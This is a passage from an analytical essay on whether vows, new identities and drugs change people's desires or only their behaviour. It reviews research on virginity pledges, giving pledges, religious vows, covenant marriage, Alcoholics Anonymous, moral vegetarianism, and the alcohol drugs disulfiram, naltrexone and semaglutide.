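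No other exercise trial here found an effect that lasted so long after the money stopped. Only 12% of the employees offered a contract signed one, so either those few changed a great deal or the offer affected people who turned it down, as seems to have happened among the Philippine smokers. The habit-stock example shows how a contract could matter more after a month of paid visits than before. At the start, only a forfeit above 1 will get the woman to the gym, but after eight visits and a missed week, 0.2 is enough. Setting the forfeit too low, as many of the savers in John's trial probably did, would then do much less harm.

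Employees who already exercised regularly were about as likely to sign a contract as the others, although they had no obvious need for one. Royer and colleagues suggest that a contract may save people the strain of relying on willpower. If so, some signers were like Lena, who would have gone anyway but would have had to talk herself into it every week.

Several years of extra visits could mean that some employees came to enjoy exercise, but could equally mean that going to the gym after work had become automatic or that people liked seeing colleagues there. The company's log-in records would look the same in each case.

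## Do vows and new identities change desires?

Some of the employees who kept using their company gym for years may have come to think of themselves as people who exercise. If so, that was an unintended effect of paying them $10 a visit, but people who take vows or join movements often hope to see themselves differently. A nun puts on a habit and sometimes takes a new name, and newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous learn to introduce themselves as alcoholics. A vow could matter from the day a person makes it, whereas Pascal's unbeliever had to attend mass for a long time before his desires changed.

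### What a vow could add

On the day of a gym visit, the woman in the earlier example values going at −1 and staying at home at 0. Suppose she has vowed in front of her friends to go every Thursday. If she would feel guilt and shame worth 1.5 for staying at home, the vow works as a penalty, like other soft commitments. If she treats the matter as closed and never compares going with staying, it works through resolve. The vow could also lead her to enjoy being someone who trains. If that enjoyment is worth 1.5 a visit, her preferences have changed.

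She goes to the gym in all three cases. The cases differ in what she would do if her friends released her from the vow that morning.

| What the vow adds | Going against staying, under the vow | If her friends release her |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and shame | −1 against −1.5: goes | −1 against 0: stays at home |
| A reason not to reconsider | −1 against 0: goes without comparing | May reopen the question |
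| Enjoyment of who she has become | +0.5 against 0: goes | +0.5 against 0: goes |

If she stops caring about exercise and about her friends' opinion, she will also feel less guilt. A vow that relies on guilt should therefore protect her better against a bad evening than against the kind of lasting change in values that the Russian nobleman feared.

In practice, guilt and identity overlap. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who brought identity into standard economic models in 2000, modeled people as gaining when they act as their kind of person should and losing when they fall short. If a woman would despise herself as a quitter, her friends can't excuse her. Her ranking of the options has changed, so this counts as preference change, but she may long for the sofa as much as ever. So we need both the persistence test and the question about craving.

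Vows are also hard to study because, like the Green Bank's locked accounts, they attract people who already want the result. If 60 of every 100 teenagers willing to vow chastity would have waited until twenty anyway, compared with 30 of every 100 who were unwilling, those who took the vow would be twice as likely to wait even if it had no effect. To measure a vow's effect, researchers have to compare people who took it with people who didn't but were otherwise just as likely to do what it requires.

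### Virginity pledges

In 1993, a movement sponsored by the Southern Baptist Church began asking American teenagers to promise publicly not to have sex before marriage. More than 2.5 million had pledged by the time the sociologists Bearman and Brückner published the main early study, *Promising the Future* (2001). They used Add Health, a national survey that interviewed adolescents at home in 1995 and again in 1996. Among those who had not had sex by the first interview, they compared how soon pledgers and non-pledgers started having sex.

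Among 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic adolescents, pledgers started having sex at a rate 34% lower than others of the same age, after adjustment for religiosity, grades, family type, romantic history and other factors. In an interview for POV's *Sex and the American Teen*, Bearman put the delay at about 18 months. Among the 997 black adolescents in the study, the pledge made no detectable difference. The pledge's effect also seemed to depend on age. It was clear between the ages of about 15½ and 17½, but the estimates for younger and older adolescents were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

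Bearman and Brückner concluded that this effect was real, not a result of selection. Their adjustments were thorough, but they had no data on the pledgers from before they pledged. The survey measured religiosity and family relationships at the same interview in which teenagers reported having already taken a pledge. The study also excluded everyone who had had sex by 1995, including any pledgers who had already broken their promise, so the remaining pledgers had all kept theirs so far. Bearman and Brückner examined this second problem and judged it negligible except among black adolescents.

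They also asked whether the effect depended on how many other students had pledged. In "socially open" schools, where students had many of their friends and romantic partners elsewhere, a pledger with no fellow pledgers of the same sex started having sex at the same rate as nonpledgers. Each additional percentage point of pledgers lowered her rate by about 2%, so in a school where 20% had pledged, her rate would be 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 times a nonpledger's.

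The opposite happened in "socially closed" schools, where most such ties were within the school. A lone pledger's rate was only 0.39 times that of a nonpledger, and it rose by about 3% with every extra percentage point of pledgers. On these figures, the difference disappears when about a third of students have pledged:

0.39 × 1.029³³ ≈ 1

Bearman and Brückner explain this by treating the pledge as part of an identity movement. In their account, being a pledger matters to a teenager if some of her peers have also pledged, but matters much less once everyone has. This fits the open schools well, but it fits less well with the lone pledgers in closed schools, who delayed the most. The estimate for schools with many pledgers also comes from a small sample. Only eight closed schools had 30% or more pledgers, and they contributed 141 adolescents to the study.

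The study offers little sign that pledging changed what teenagers wanted. Bearman and Brückner write that pledgers pledged because they did not want to have sex, and that the pledge helped them not to. If so, the vow protected an existing preference against pressure from others, which about a quarter of adolescents reported. A public promise gives a teenager something to say to a boyfriend and may keep some people from asking. The pledge could then work by changing how other people behave, without changing the teenager's desires or relying on guilt.

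Guilt after breaking the pledge doesn't seem to have been a large penalty either. Most adolescents who had sex between the interviews lost some self-esteem compared with those who hadn't, but pledgers lost no more than others, and the same was true of depression scores. Guilt could still have deterred some pledgers from having sex, because those who would have felt worst may be the ones who kept their promise.

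Adolescents who broke the pledge had about a third lower odds of using contraception the first time they had sex than other adolescents. Buying condoms means planning to break the vow, so someone who takes it seriously has a reason not to buy them. A broken pledge could therefore lead to a pregnancy, whereas someone who breaks a gym contract because the forfeit is too small to be effective loses only that money.

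In a later survey of the same people as young adults, 88% of the pledgers who had become sexually active had done so before marriage, and pledgers were as likely as others to have a sexually transmitted disease. Healy (2005), in *AddHealth Returns*, quotes both findings from the *Los Angeles Times*. The 88% excludes pledgers who had not had sex, so the share of all pledgers who broke their pledge was lower.

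Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient teenagers?*, used the same survey but dealt with selection more strictly. She started with 3,440 people aged 15 or over who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. By 1996, 289 of them said they had pledged. She matched these with 645 non-pledgers who had given similar answers in 1995 about religion, sex and birth control. The pledge could not have influenced those answers because they came before it.

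Five years later, the pledgers and the matched nonpledgers did not differ in premarital sex, age at first sex, number of lifetime partners or sexually transmitted disease. Pledgers had 0.1 fewer partners in the past year and were less likely to use birth control. The conference abstract of the study, *Patient teenagers* (2008), reports that 84% of pledgers said they had never taken a pledge.

Some people who denied having pledged may have forgotten a card they signed at a rally, and others may not have wanted to admit that they had broken a promise. Neither would be expected if pledging had given them a new identity. The denials can also bias any study that asks adults whether they once pledged. If people who broke the pledge tend to deny making it, pledgers will look much more faithful than they were.

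Rosenbaum's result doesn't fully refute the earlier one. She studied only people who were at least 15 and first reported a pledge in 1996, and with 289 people she could detect only a fairly large effect. *Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (2008) used another national sample, aged 12 to 17 in 2001, and also compared pledgers with nonpledgers who had resembled them beforehand. It estimated that about 34% of pledgers started having sex within three years, compared with about 42% of the nonpledgers. It therefore remains plausible that pledging modestly delays sex for some teenagers. None of these studies gives a reason to think the pledge reduced anyone's desire.

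### Promising a tenth of one's income

Adults who take the 10% Pledge from Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving, promise to donate at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities, and nobody fines them if they stop. The charity encourages pledgers to log their donations, so it has an unusually long record of how well people keep a voluntary vow.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that the share of pledgers who recorded any donation fell quickly and then levelled off. In percentages, the curve that fits the data is

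P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

where t is the number of years after the first. This gives 59% in the first year, 44% a year later, 36% a year after that, and 29% after five years. Those who kept recording gave about $8,500 a year on average, and in recent groups of pledgers that amount stayed roughly constant.

These figures measure recording, which isn't quite the same as keeping the pledge. A pledger who records a gift of $20 counts as a donor that year, so the share giving a full tenth may be lower. Pledgers can also give without recording it, but Whitfield's team surveyed those who had stopped recording and found no meaningful sign that most were still giving. The team estimated that unrecorded gifts add only 14% to the recorded total.

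Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

The remaining 28% keep giving with only their promise to hold them to it. The pledge may have changed their desires, or they may have been committed givers from the start and the pledge did nothing to them. The curve would look the same either way. In the evaluation, Whitfield's team concluded from surveys of pledgers that only about a third of pledge donations happened because of Giving What We Can, and their cautious estimate was 26%. People are not very reliable judges of what they would have done without a vow, but by their own account most of the money would have been donated anyway.

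Comparisons with people who haven't pledged have the same problem. In a 2017 survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, 69% of Giving What We Can members had given enough to keep the pledge, averaged over two years, compared with 17.6% of nonmembers. But people who already give a tenth of their income have the least to lose by promising to do so, and pledgers who had lapsed were probably less likely to answer the survey.

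People who take a Trial Pledge for a limited period before taking the 10% Pledge keep giving much longer than the average 10% pledger. The trial could strengthen the habit of giving, or it could just show people whether they can live on the remaining money, so that those who can't never make the lifelong promise. Either way, a trial is a sensible precaution.

### Convents and covenant marriages

Catholic religious orders have used trial periods for centuries. A new member spends at least a year as a novice, then takes temporary vows for several years, and only then takes vows of poverty, chastity and obedience for life. In 2013, Archbishop José Rodríguez Carballo, an official of the Vatican department responsible for religious orders, reported that 13,123 people left their orders between 2008 and 2012, or about 2,600 a year. He put the annual rate at roughly 2.5 per 1,000 members.

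At that rate, about 7% would leave over thirty years, far fewer than stop recording donations within two years. However, the Vatican's figures largely omit people who leave when their temporary vows end, since they need no dispensation from Rome. Many of those who would not have lasted have therefore already left before the count begins.

People who stay are also constrained by much more than a promise. A nun of sixty who leaves may have no savings, no recent work experience and no home of her own, and nearly everyone she knows may live in the convent. Among the reasons people leave, Rodríguez Carballo mentioned the loss of a sense of belonging to the community as well as troubles of faith and affection. Official records don't distinguish a sister who no longer wants a family from one who wants one every day and stays, and they don't show how many who left still felt bound by their vows.

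Covenant marriage, which Louisiana introduced in 1997 as an optional form of marriage, is a vow that the law helps to enforce. Couples get counselling before the wedding, sign a declaration that marriage is for life, and accept narrower grounds for divorce. Without fault such as adultery or abuse, they generally have to live apart for two years before they can divorce, compared with about six months under ordinary law at the time. Covenant marriage therefore mostly restricts options by delaying divorce, with a public vow added.

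Only one or two percent of couples chose covenant marriage. The sociologists Steven Nock, Laura Sanchez and James Wright followed several hundred newlywed couples in Louisiana, some in covenant marriages and some in standard ones. The covenant couples divorced much less often in the first years. They were also more religious, held more traditional views about marriage and were less likely to have lived together beforehand, and much of the gap reflected those differences. Some of the gap may come from the required counselling, which would help couples regardless of what they had signed.

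Even if the law kept a couple together, that would not show that the vow had changed their feelings. Divorce records are particularly poor evidence here, because the longer waiting period lowers the divorce rate in the early years even among couples who have already decided to part. To learn whether a vow makes people want their marriage more, researchers would have to track couples' feelings from before the wedding.

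### Being a voter

Vows bind people to an act, and many also give them a name for the person who does it, such as pledger, sister or husband. If the name alone can change behaviour, the rest of the vow might be unnecessary. In a 2011 study, the psychologist Christopher Bryan and three colleagues tested whether such a name affects voting. Just before an election, they surveyed people, asking some how important it was "to vote" and others how important it was "to be a voter". Then they checked official records to see who had voted.

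In the 2008 presidential election in California, 95.5% of people who had read about "being a voter" voted, compared with 81.8% of those who had read about "voting". In the 2009 election for governor in New Jersey, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. The wording was assigned at random, so selection can't explain the gap. The psychologists who ran the experiments argued that the noun made voting a way to be a worthy kind of person. But the samples were small, with 88 people in California and 214 in New Jersey, and a gain of 11 to 14 percentage points from one noun is far larger than campaigns usually achieve with phone calls and letters.

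Alan Gerber and three other political scientists repeated the experiment on a much larger scale during the 2014 primary elections and published the result in 2016. The two wordings had about the same effect. A short, ordinary reminder to vote did better than either version of the survey.

Bryan and two of his original colleagues replied that the test was unfair because few people care about a primary with little at stake, so people don't want to claim the identity of a voter in one. They said the wording works only when the election matters to people and they take the survey close enough to the vote. Gerber and two colleagues then ran another experiment, designed to answer such objections, and again found no effect. In 2019, Bryan and others reanalysed data from the dispute and argued that the choices researchers make when they design and analyse a replication had hidden a real effect.

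The reply has some merit, since the theory does require an identity that people value. But it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever the wording fails, defenders of the theory can say that people didn't value the identity enough in that election. The two large experiments seem more reliable to me than the two small ones, and the effect is probably small or absent in most elections.

Even the original results would not show that anyone's desires had changed. The surveys relied on people already wanting to be good citizens, and reminded them of that desire within about a day of the vote. Nobody checked whether the same people were more eager to vote at the next election.

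### Alcoholics Anonymous

Members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) attend frequent meetings, work through twelve steps with a more experienced sponsor, and go on calling themselves alcoholics after decades without a drink. The only requirement for joining is a desire to stop drinking, which in Frankfurt's terms is close to a second-order volition. AA's main text is ambiguous about whether the craving for alcohol goes away. It says members will come to recoil from alcohol, but also that they are never cured and have only "a daily reprieve".

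People who keep going to AA are presumably more determined than those who stop, so comparing them shows little about AA's effect. Researchers can't assign people to AA itself, but they can randomly assign them to a therapist who encourages them to attend, a treatment called twelve-step facilitation. In 2020, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri reviewed this research for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They covered 27 studies, most of them randomised, with 10,565 participants.

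In the trials that compared standardised versions of the treatments, 42% of people encouraged to join AA were completely abstinent a year later, against 35% of those who received other treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. This advantage continued at two and three years. On other measures, such as how much people drank on drinking days, AA did about as well as the alternatives.

In 2014, Humphreys and two colleagues dealt with selection another way. They measured only the effect of the extra AA attendance that random encouragement had produced, so a person's own determination could not account for the result. That extra attendance led to more days without alcohol, except among people already heavily involved in AA, for whom further encouragement made little difference.

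In 2012, Kelly and colleagues studied how AA affects drinking, using data on 1,726 people from Project MATCH, a large American trial of treatments for alcohol problems. They measured AA attendance, then possible causes of change, then drinking, and estimated how much of the link between attendance and drinking each cause explained. Changes in the people members spent time with and greater confidence that they could stay sober in social situations explained most of the link. Among people who had just left intensive treatment, increased spirituality also explained some of it.

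A man who drops his drinking friends gets fewer invitations to the bar, and a man with a sponsor has someone to disappoint. These are changes in his options and penalties. Confidence isn't a desire either, because it is a belief about what he can do. But attendance wasn't randomized in this analysis, and people who were already losing interest in alcohol may have found it easier to change their friends. Statistical analyses like this are better at showing which changes accompanied sobriety than which ones caused it.

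Direct evidence about craving is much thinner. In 2017, Marc Galanter and colleagues showed pictures of alcohol to 20 long-standing AA members in a brain scanner. The members reported less craving after reciting AA prayers than after reading a newspaper. Although they had been sober for years, they still reported some craving after the pictures. The prayers helped them manage a desire, but the study doesn't show that membership had removed it. The study also had no comparison group of people who had stayed sober without AA.

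Self-image is also linked to success in recovery. Sarah Buckingham and colleagues reported in 2013 that people in recovery who identified more with recovering addicts than with active ones were more confident of staying abstinent and less likely to have relapsed. But relapsing makes it harder to think of oneself as recovering, so the relapse may have come first.

There is therefore good evidence that AA changes behaviour, and fairly good evidence that the company of other members is a large part of the reason. Testing whether the change persists would mean following people after they stop attending, but they have usually chosen to stop, which brings back the selection problem. People who never stop still have the company and the penalties, as a factory worker still has fixed hours.

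### When temptation becomes disgust

The psychologist Paul Rozin studied what he called *moralization*, in which people start to treat a matter of taste as a matter of right and wrong. This is easier to recognise as a change in desire. In 1997, he and two colleagues compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods.

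The difference matters because people feel disgust while eating, whereas the health effects come later. Suppose a steak would bring a woman 5 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of regret later. With the gym example's weight of 0.5 on the future, eating it is worth 5 − 4 = +1, so she eats it and later regrets it. If she finds meat disgusting and the steak would bring only 1 unit of pleasure, eating it is worth 1 − 4 = −3. The temptation is gone, so she doesn't need a vow or a forfeit, even though she is no more patient than before.

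In 1999, Rozin and Leher Singh questioned college students, their parents and their grandparents about smoking. People who regarded smoking as immoral tended to find it disgusting, and moral disapproval was more closely linked to disgust than to beliefs about health. This helps explain how a once-fashionable habit came to repel so many people. But most of their evidence concerns attitudes towards smoking in general, and a smoker can be disgusted by the smell of an ashtray and still want a cigarette. They didn't follow smokers as they quit, so their evidence can't show that those who came to see smoking as wrong then lost their craving.

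It is uncertain whether the vegetarians' moral beliefs or their disgust at meat came first. People who already disliked the texture or the blood could have found it easy to give up meat and then adopted the moral reasons. Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2003. If a squeamish temperament led people to moral vegetarianism, moral vegetarians should be more easily disgusted by other things too, such as insects or bodily fluids. They weren't, which suggests that the moral belief usually comes first and the disgust follows. The result doesn't rule out that some of them disliked meat in particular from the start.

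The change is also not permanent for everyone. Faunalytics, an animal-protection research organisation, surveyed more than 11,000 American adults in 2014 and found about five former vegetarians and vegans for every current one. About a third of those who gave up the diet did so within three months. This may be because disgust takes time to develop, or develops only in some people. Studies of long-standing vegetarians mostly cover people who did develop it, just as the Vatican's figures mostly describe people who had stayed through their temporary vows.

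### Which of these are changes of desire?

Only the moral vegetarians report something that looks like a reduced desire for the food itself, and not just a change in conduct. Where pledging delayed sex among teenagers, the delay seems to have come from the company of other pledgers and from having a public reason to refuse. AA also seems to work largely through the company of other members. The longer waiting period for divorce in Louisiana's covenant marriages restricts what couples can do. For nuns and for people who keep giving a tenth of their income, the records don't show whether their desires changed or whether they kept their vows out of resolve, guilt, dependence on a community or a wish they had before the vow.

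The AA and vegetarian findings together make the strongest case for identity change. Experiments on AA provide evidence that people who join a group built around a new description of themselves can change a very stubborn behaviour for years. The vegetarian findings show that people can stop finding an act tempting at all when they come to see it as beneath them or wrong. Unlike most binding devices, identity can also cover situations nobody planned for. A person who thinks of herself as an athlete may take the stairs, which a contract for eight gym visits would not cover.

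The main weakness is that nobody has shown, in the same people, that a new identity causes a change and that the change is in what they want. The AA trials randomised people but measured only drinks and sober days, while the research on disgust asked about feelings but compared people who had chosen their own groups. A better test would randomly encourage some drinkers to attend AA and give others another treatment. It would ask about craving beforehand and again after some of the AA group had stopped going to meetings. If their craving had fallen further than the other group's and stayed lower without the meetings, the change would be hard to explain by company or shame.

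## What do drugs for drinking show about punishing a desire versus reducing it?

Alcoholics Anonymous changes a member's friends, confidence and self-description at once, so it is hard to tell whether it also reduces craving. Drugs are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo. Disulfiram (Antabuse) makes people ill if they drink, while naltrexone and semaglutide seem to weaken the wish to drink. Because both kinds of drug target the same problem, they allow a closely matched comparison between restricting an option and changing a preference.

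Suppose an evening in a bar would bring a man 5 units of pleasure and, later, 8 units of regret, and he gives the regret half weight, as in the steak example. The sizes of the drugs' effects in the table are made up.

| | Pleasure tonight | Sickness tonight | Regret, at half weight | Value of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5 | 0 | −4 | +1: drinks |
| Disulfiram | 5 | −6 | −4 | −5: stays sober |
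| Naltrexone or semaglutide | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1: stays sober |

Either drug keeps him sober, but on disulfiram he still wants the evening as much as ever. When either drug wears off, the value goes back to +1 if nothing else about him has changed.

### A pill that makes drinkers ill

The body breaks alcohol down into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and an enzyme then turns that into something harmless. Disulfiram blocks the enzyme, so if the patient drinks, acetaldehyde builds up and causes a racing heart, flushing, nausea and vomiting. A patient who doesn't drink feels none of this, so *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) attributes the drug's effect mainly to fear of the reaction. The drug works like the forfeit in a gym contract, except that the penalty is sickness and comes almost at once, which suits someone who discounts anything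 in the future.

The enzyme stays blocked for days after the last pill, sometimes up to two weeks, so a patient can't skip a pill this morning and drink safely tonight. He has to plan a relapse days ahead, which means disulfiram imposes a delay as well as a penalty.

Richard Fuller and colleagues published the largest trial of disulfiram in 1986. They assigned 605 men at American Veterans Administration hospitals to one of three groups for a year. One group got a normal dose of 250 milligrams a day, and another got 1 milligram, which is too little to cause a reaction to alcohol. Both were told they were taking disulfiram. The third group got a vitamin and knew it.

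Fear of the reaction was not enough to make either disulfiram group clearly more likely than the vitamin group to stay sober all year. The shares who did were 18.8% on the full dose, 22.5% on the tiny dose and 16.1% on the vitamin, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of the 577 men who finished the trial had taken their pills as instructed. In all three groups, those who had were more likely to stay sober. Since a vitamin doesn't stop anyone drinking, this suggests that the more determined men both took their pills and avoided alcohol. The full dose did reduce reported drinking days among men who drank during the year and kept up with their interviews.

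Skinner and colleagues combined this trial with 21 others and measured each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. In open trials, where patients knew what they were taking, disulfiram beat the alternatives by 0.70. In blinded trials, the difference was 0.01. They had predicted this, because a patient who might be taking disulfiram has reason to fear a drink even if his pill is a dummy. In their view, blinding hides the effect of the threat because both groups face it.

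This explanation is plausible, but the trials don't isolate the effect of the threat. Of the seven trials with a blinded comparison, six left patients to take their pills unsupervised, and the seventh supervised only some patients. In open trials, the effect was 0.82 when a relative, friend or clinic worker watched the patient take each dose, and 0.26 (not statistically significant) without supervision. So the blinded trials may have failed partly because many patients weren't taking the drug.

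Open trials can also be biased, because patients and staff who expect a treatment to work may try harder or report more success. Five of the open, supervised trials came from one research group in India, and all five found large effects. A 2020 review, *Treatment interventions to maintain abstinence from alcohol in primary care*, used stricter methods and found only limited evidence that disulfiram helps people stay abstinent.

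A British trial comes closer to separating the threat from the supervision. In *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1992), Jonathan Chick and colleagues had 126 patients each name someone to watch them take either disulfiram or vitamin C for six months. An assessor who didn't know which pill each patient took judged that abstinent days had risen by an average of 100 on disulfiram and 69 on the vitamin. Both groups had someone watching, so the extra 31 days probably came from the threat, although some patients may also have done worse on the vitamin because they were disappointed to get it. On this evidence, the threat works when someone else makes sure the patient takes the drug.

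### Taking the pleasure out of drinking

Alcohol causes the brain to release its own opioids, which account for part of the pleasure of drinking. Naltrexone blocks the receptors these opioids act on. *Medications for the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* explains that people then enjoy drinking less, and that a patient who drinks while taking naltrexone doesn't get ill.

A drug that only made alcohol less enjoyable might seem to leave the drinker's preferences unchanged, as watering down the drink would. In Stigler and Becker's terms, he would get less euphoria from each glass but want euphoria as much as before. If his demand for euphoria were as inelastic as they thought the heroin user's was, he would drink more to make up for the loss. But patients drink less on average, and reviews also report reduced craving, which would be harder to explain if the drug only made each drink less enjoyable.

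Naltrexone's effect is modest. The review *Management of alcohol use disorder in patients with chronic liver disease* cites a large meta-analysis in which doctors had to treat 12 people with 50 milligrams a day to prevent one from returning to heavy drinking, and 20 to prevent one from drinking at all. Melissa McPheeters and colleagues updated that analysis in 2023 and got similar figures, 11 and 18. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, which compared nine reviews of naltrexone, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Several of those reviews found no significant effect on abstinence. One that found a benefit reported that the drug reduced the share of days people drank by 2.8 percentage points.

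Naltrexone beats a placebo in blinded trials, but disulfiram has not been shown to. Disulfiram relies on the threat of illness, which can deter only patients who believe that drinking will make them ill. A drug that weakens the desire to drink should work even on a patient who doesn't know whether he is taking it.

In direct comparisons, the threat has worked better than reducing desire. Skinner and colleagues found nine open trials of disulfiram against naltrexone, in which disulfiram did better by 0.77 standard deviations. In one that followed 100 men for a year, 82% of those on disulfiram avoided relapse, compared with 42% on naltrexone. However, that trial came from the Indian group, and every dose was supervised in seven of the nine trials, which favours disulfiram if its main weakness is that patients stop taking it. So a well-enforced penalty can change behaviour more than a mild reduction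 in desire, but patients in ordinary treatment usually have nobody watching them take a pill.

### Semaglutide

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity, and some patients reported losing interest in alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people low weekly doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The participants were not trying to cut down on drinking, so resolve is an unlikely explanation for any change. Weekly craving, scored from 0 to 30 on a questionnaire, fell more on semaglutide. People taking it also had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days.

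Before and near the end of treatment, the researchers also offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked. People on semaglutide drank less, but they didn't wait longer to start and were no more likely to refuse the drink altogether. The drug seems to have reduced how much they wanted once they had started, without making them more patient. Only 25 people had complete data on how much they drank, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

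*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger trial with 108 Danish patients who had obesity and were seeking treatment. A nurse injected them with semaglutide or placebo every week for 26 weeks. Patients wore blindfolds and headphones so that the sight or click of the injection pen wouldn't reveal which they were getting. All were also offered up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

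At the start, patients drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo. After adjusting for patients' starting levels, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo, on the same 0-to-30 scale.

Patients on placebo said they had cut their total alcohol by nearly half, but blood tests showed no change in their average level of phosphatidyl ethanol, a substance the body forms from alcohol. They had probably overstated how much less they were drinking, which casts doubt on the size of the reported improvements. The level did fall in the semaglutide group, so the drug seems to have had an effect on drinking that patients' wish to please the researchers can't explain.

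Klausen and colleagues estimate that doctors would have to treat 4.3 patients with semaglutide for one extra person to move down two levels on a four-level scale of drinking risk. They put the figure for approved drugs at 7 or more. But the margin of error for the semaglutide estimate runs from 2.3 to 30, so the trial can't show that semaglutide is better than naltrexone.

Semaglutide may also work partly by making people feel unwell. In the Danish trial, 57% of patients on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7% on placebo, and 24% of those on semaglutide developed an aversion to some foods. If they drank less because they felt sick, semaglutide would resemble a mild form of disulfiram. Klausen and colleagues think this unlikely because the nausea mostly passed while the effect on drinking lasted. But they didn't measure how severe the symptoms were, so they couldn't check whether the sickest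 patients cut down the most. A September 2026 editorial, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, treats reward, weight loss and aversion as possible explanations that researchers haven't yet separated.

Smaller or related trials have had mixed results. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of semaglutide pills in 50 adults, in which those on the drug had fewer heavy drinking days and less day-to-day craving. But the trial missed its main target, participants didn't drink less often, and the drug didn't eliminate craving in laboratory tests, according to Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026). *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that exenatide, an older drug of the same type, had no overall effect on heavy drinking in 127 patients, only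 58 of whom completed the trial.

In two of the semaglutide trials, people drank less at a time but not on fewer days. This could be because starting to drink is partly a habit, like eating popcorn at the cinema, and a weaker desire would not interrupt that habit.

### When the drug wears off

Semaglutide meets one of the conditions for a changed desire, because people report less craving while they take it. Another condition is that the change persists after they stop, but Klausen and colleagues collected no information on drinking after the last week of treatment, which they call a key limitation.

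Researchers have run this test on body weight. In a trial published in 2021, Domenica Rubino and colleagues gave semaglutide to people with overweight or obesity for 20 weeks, then randomly switched some of the 803 who remained to a placebo without telling them. Over the next 48 weeks, those who stayed on the drug lost a further 7.9% of their weight, while those who switched gained 6.9%. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in 2026 that patients regain weight quickly after stopping such drugs but keep off about a quarter of what they lost.

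Weight is only an indirect sign of appetite, but the simplest explanation for the regain is that hunger came back. If so, these people really had wanted less food for months, but only while the injections continued. A change in desire can therefore be temporary. Omar, the gym member who came to find exercise easier, needed nothing more to keep going, whereas these patients were in Ruth's position as soon as the drug left their bodies.

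Alcohol may be different, because the body responds to weight loss by increasing hunger but has no similar mechanism for restoring a former level of drinking. Six months of drinking less might also run down the habit stock. In that case semaglutide could work like the eight paid gym visits, after which the woman in the example no longer needed the money. Smokers in the Philippines were still more likely to have quit six months after their contracts ended, which offers some support for this. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, said the benefits are uncertain after people stop taking semaglutide.

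The evidence on naltrexone doesn't settle the matter either. In COMBINE, an American trial of about 1,400 people published in 2006, patients on naltrexone were about 22% less likely than those on placebo to return to heavy drinking at any given time during the 16 weeks of treatment. A year after treatment, the differences were similar in size but no longer statistically significant, so some of the benefit may have lasted, or none.

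Disulfiram could in principle produce a lasting change too. Skinner and colleagues cite the view that patients learn to live without alcohol by facing the usual temptations sober for months, which is Pascal's method with a penalty added. But their analysis measured success at the end of treatment, so we can't tell from it whether the learning lasted.

### Deciding to take the next dose

All these drugs work only if the patient keeps taking them, and each dose imposes a burden now for a later benefit. The man in the example faces the same problem with a pill as the gym member did with a visit. Preventing a night of drinking spares him 8 units of regret but takes away 5 of pleasure, a net gain of 3. In the morning, when the whole evening is still ahead, he values that gain at 1.5, so he will take the pill if the burden of its side effects and the nuisance of taking it is less than 1.5. A week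 ahead, he would plan to take it if the burden were less than 3. If the burden is between 1.5 and 3, he will plan to take the pill every week and skip it every morning.

The drinker has replaced the problem of not drinking with a smaller problem of the same kind, taking the pill. That is progress if the pill is easy to take, but the similarity explains why treatment so often fails at this stage. A supervisor is a second commitment device that protects the first. Like the Russian nobleman's wife, she can hold him to a decision he has begun to regret.

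With an injection, the man has to decide less often whether to take the drug. If he would otherwise drink every night, a monthly injection prevents 30 nights of drinking. That is worth 45 to him on the day of the injection, which would outweigh even a painful one. Drug makers introduced a monthly form of naltrexone partly for this reason, and *A Narrative Review of Current and Emerging Trends* gives better compliance as its purpose. Its benefit still seems modest. Klausen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than on placebo. Doctors have also implanted disulfiram under the skin, mostly with disappointing results.

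The temptation to stop treatment probably differs between the two kinds of drug. Every time he passes a bar, a patient on disulfiram who still craves alcohol has a reason to stop taking it, but he also knows why he needs it. Some people want the drug for that reason. Skinner and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which 63 of the 158 people who declined to take part did so because they wanted to be sure of getting disulfiram.

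A patient who no longer craves alcohol has less reason to escape the treatment, but he may stop because he thinks he is cured. Projection bias, which Acland and Levy found in gym members, could make it hard for him to believe, after three months without craving, that it would return if he stopped the injections. None of the trials discussed here tested this. Klausen and colleagues couldn't have, because a nurse gave every injection and patients received an average of about 24 or 25 in 26 weeks.

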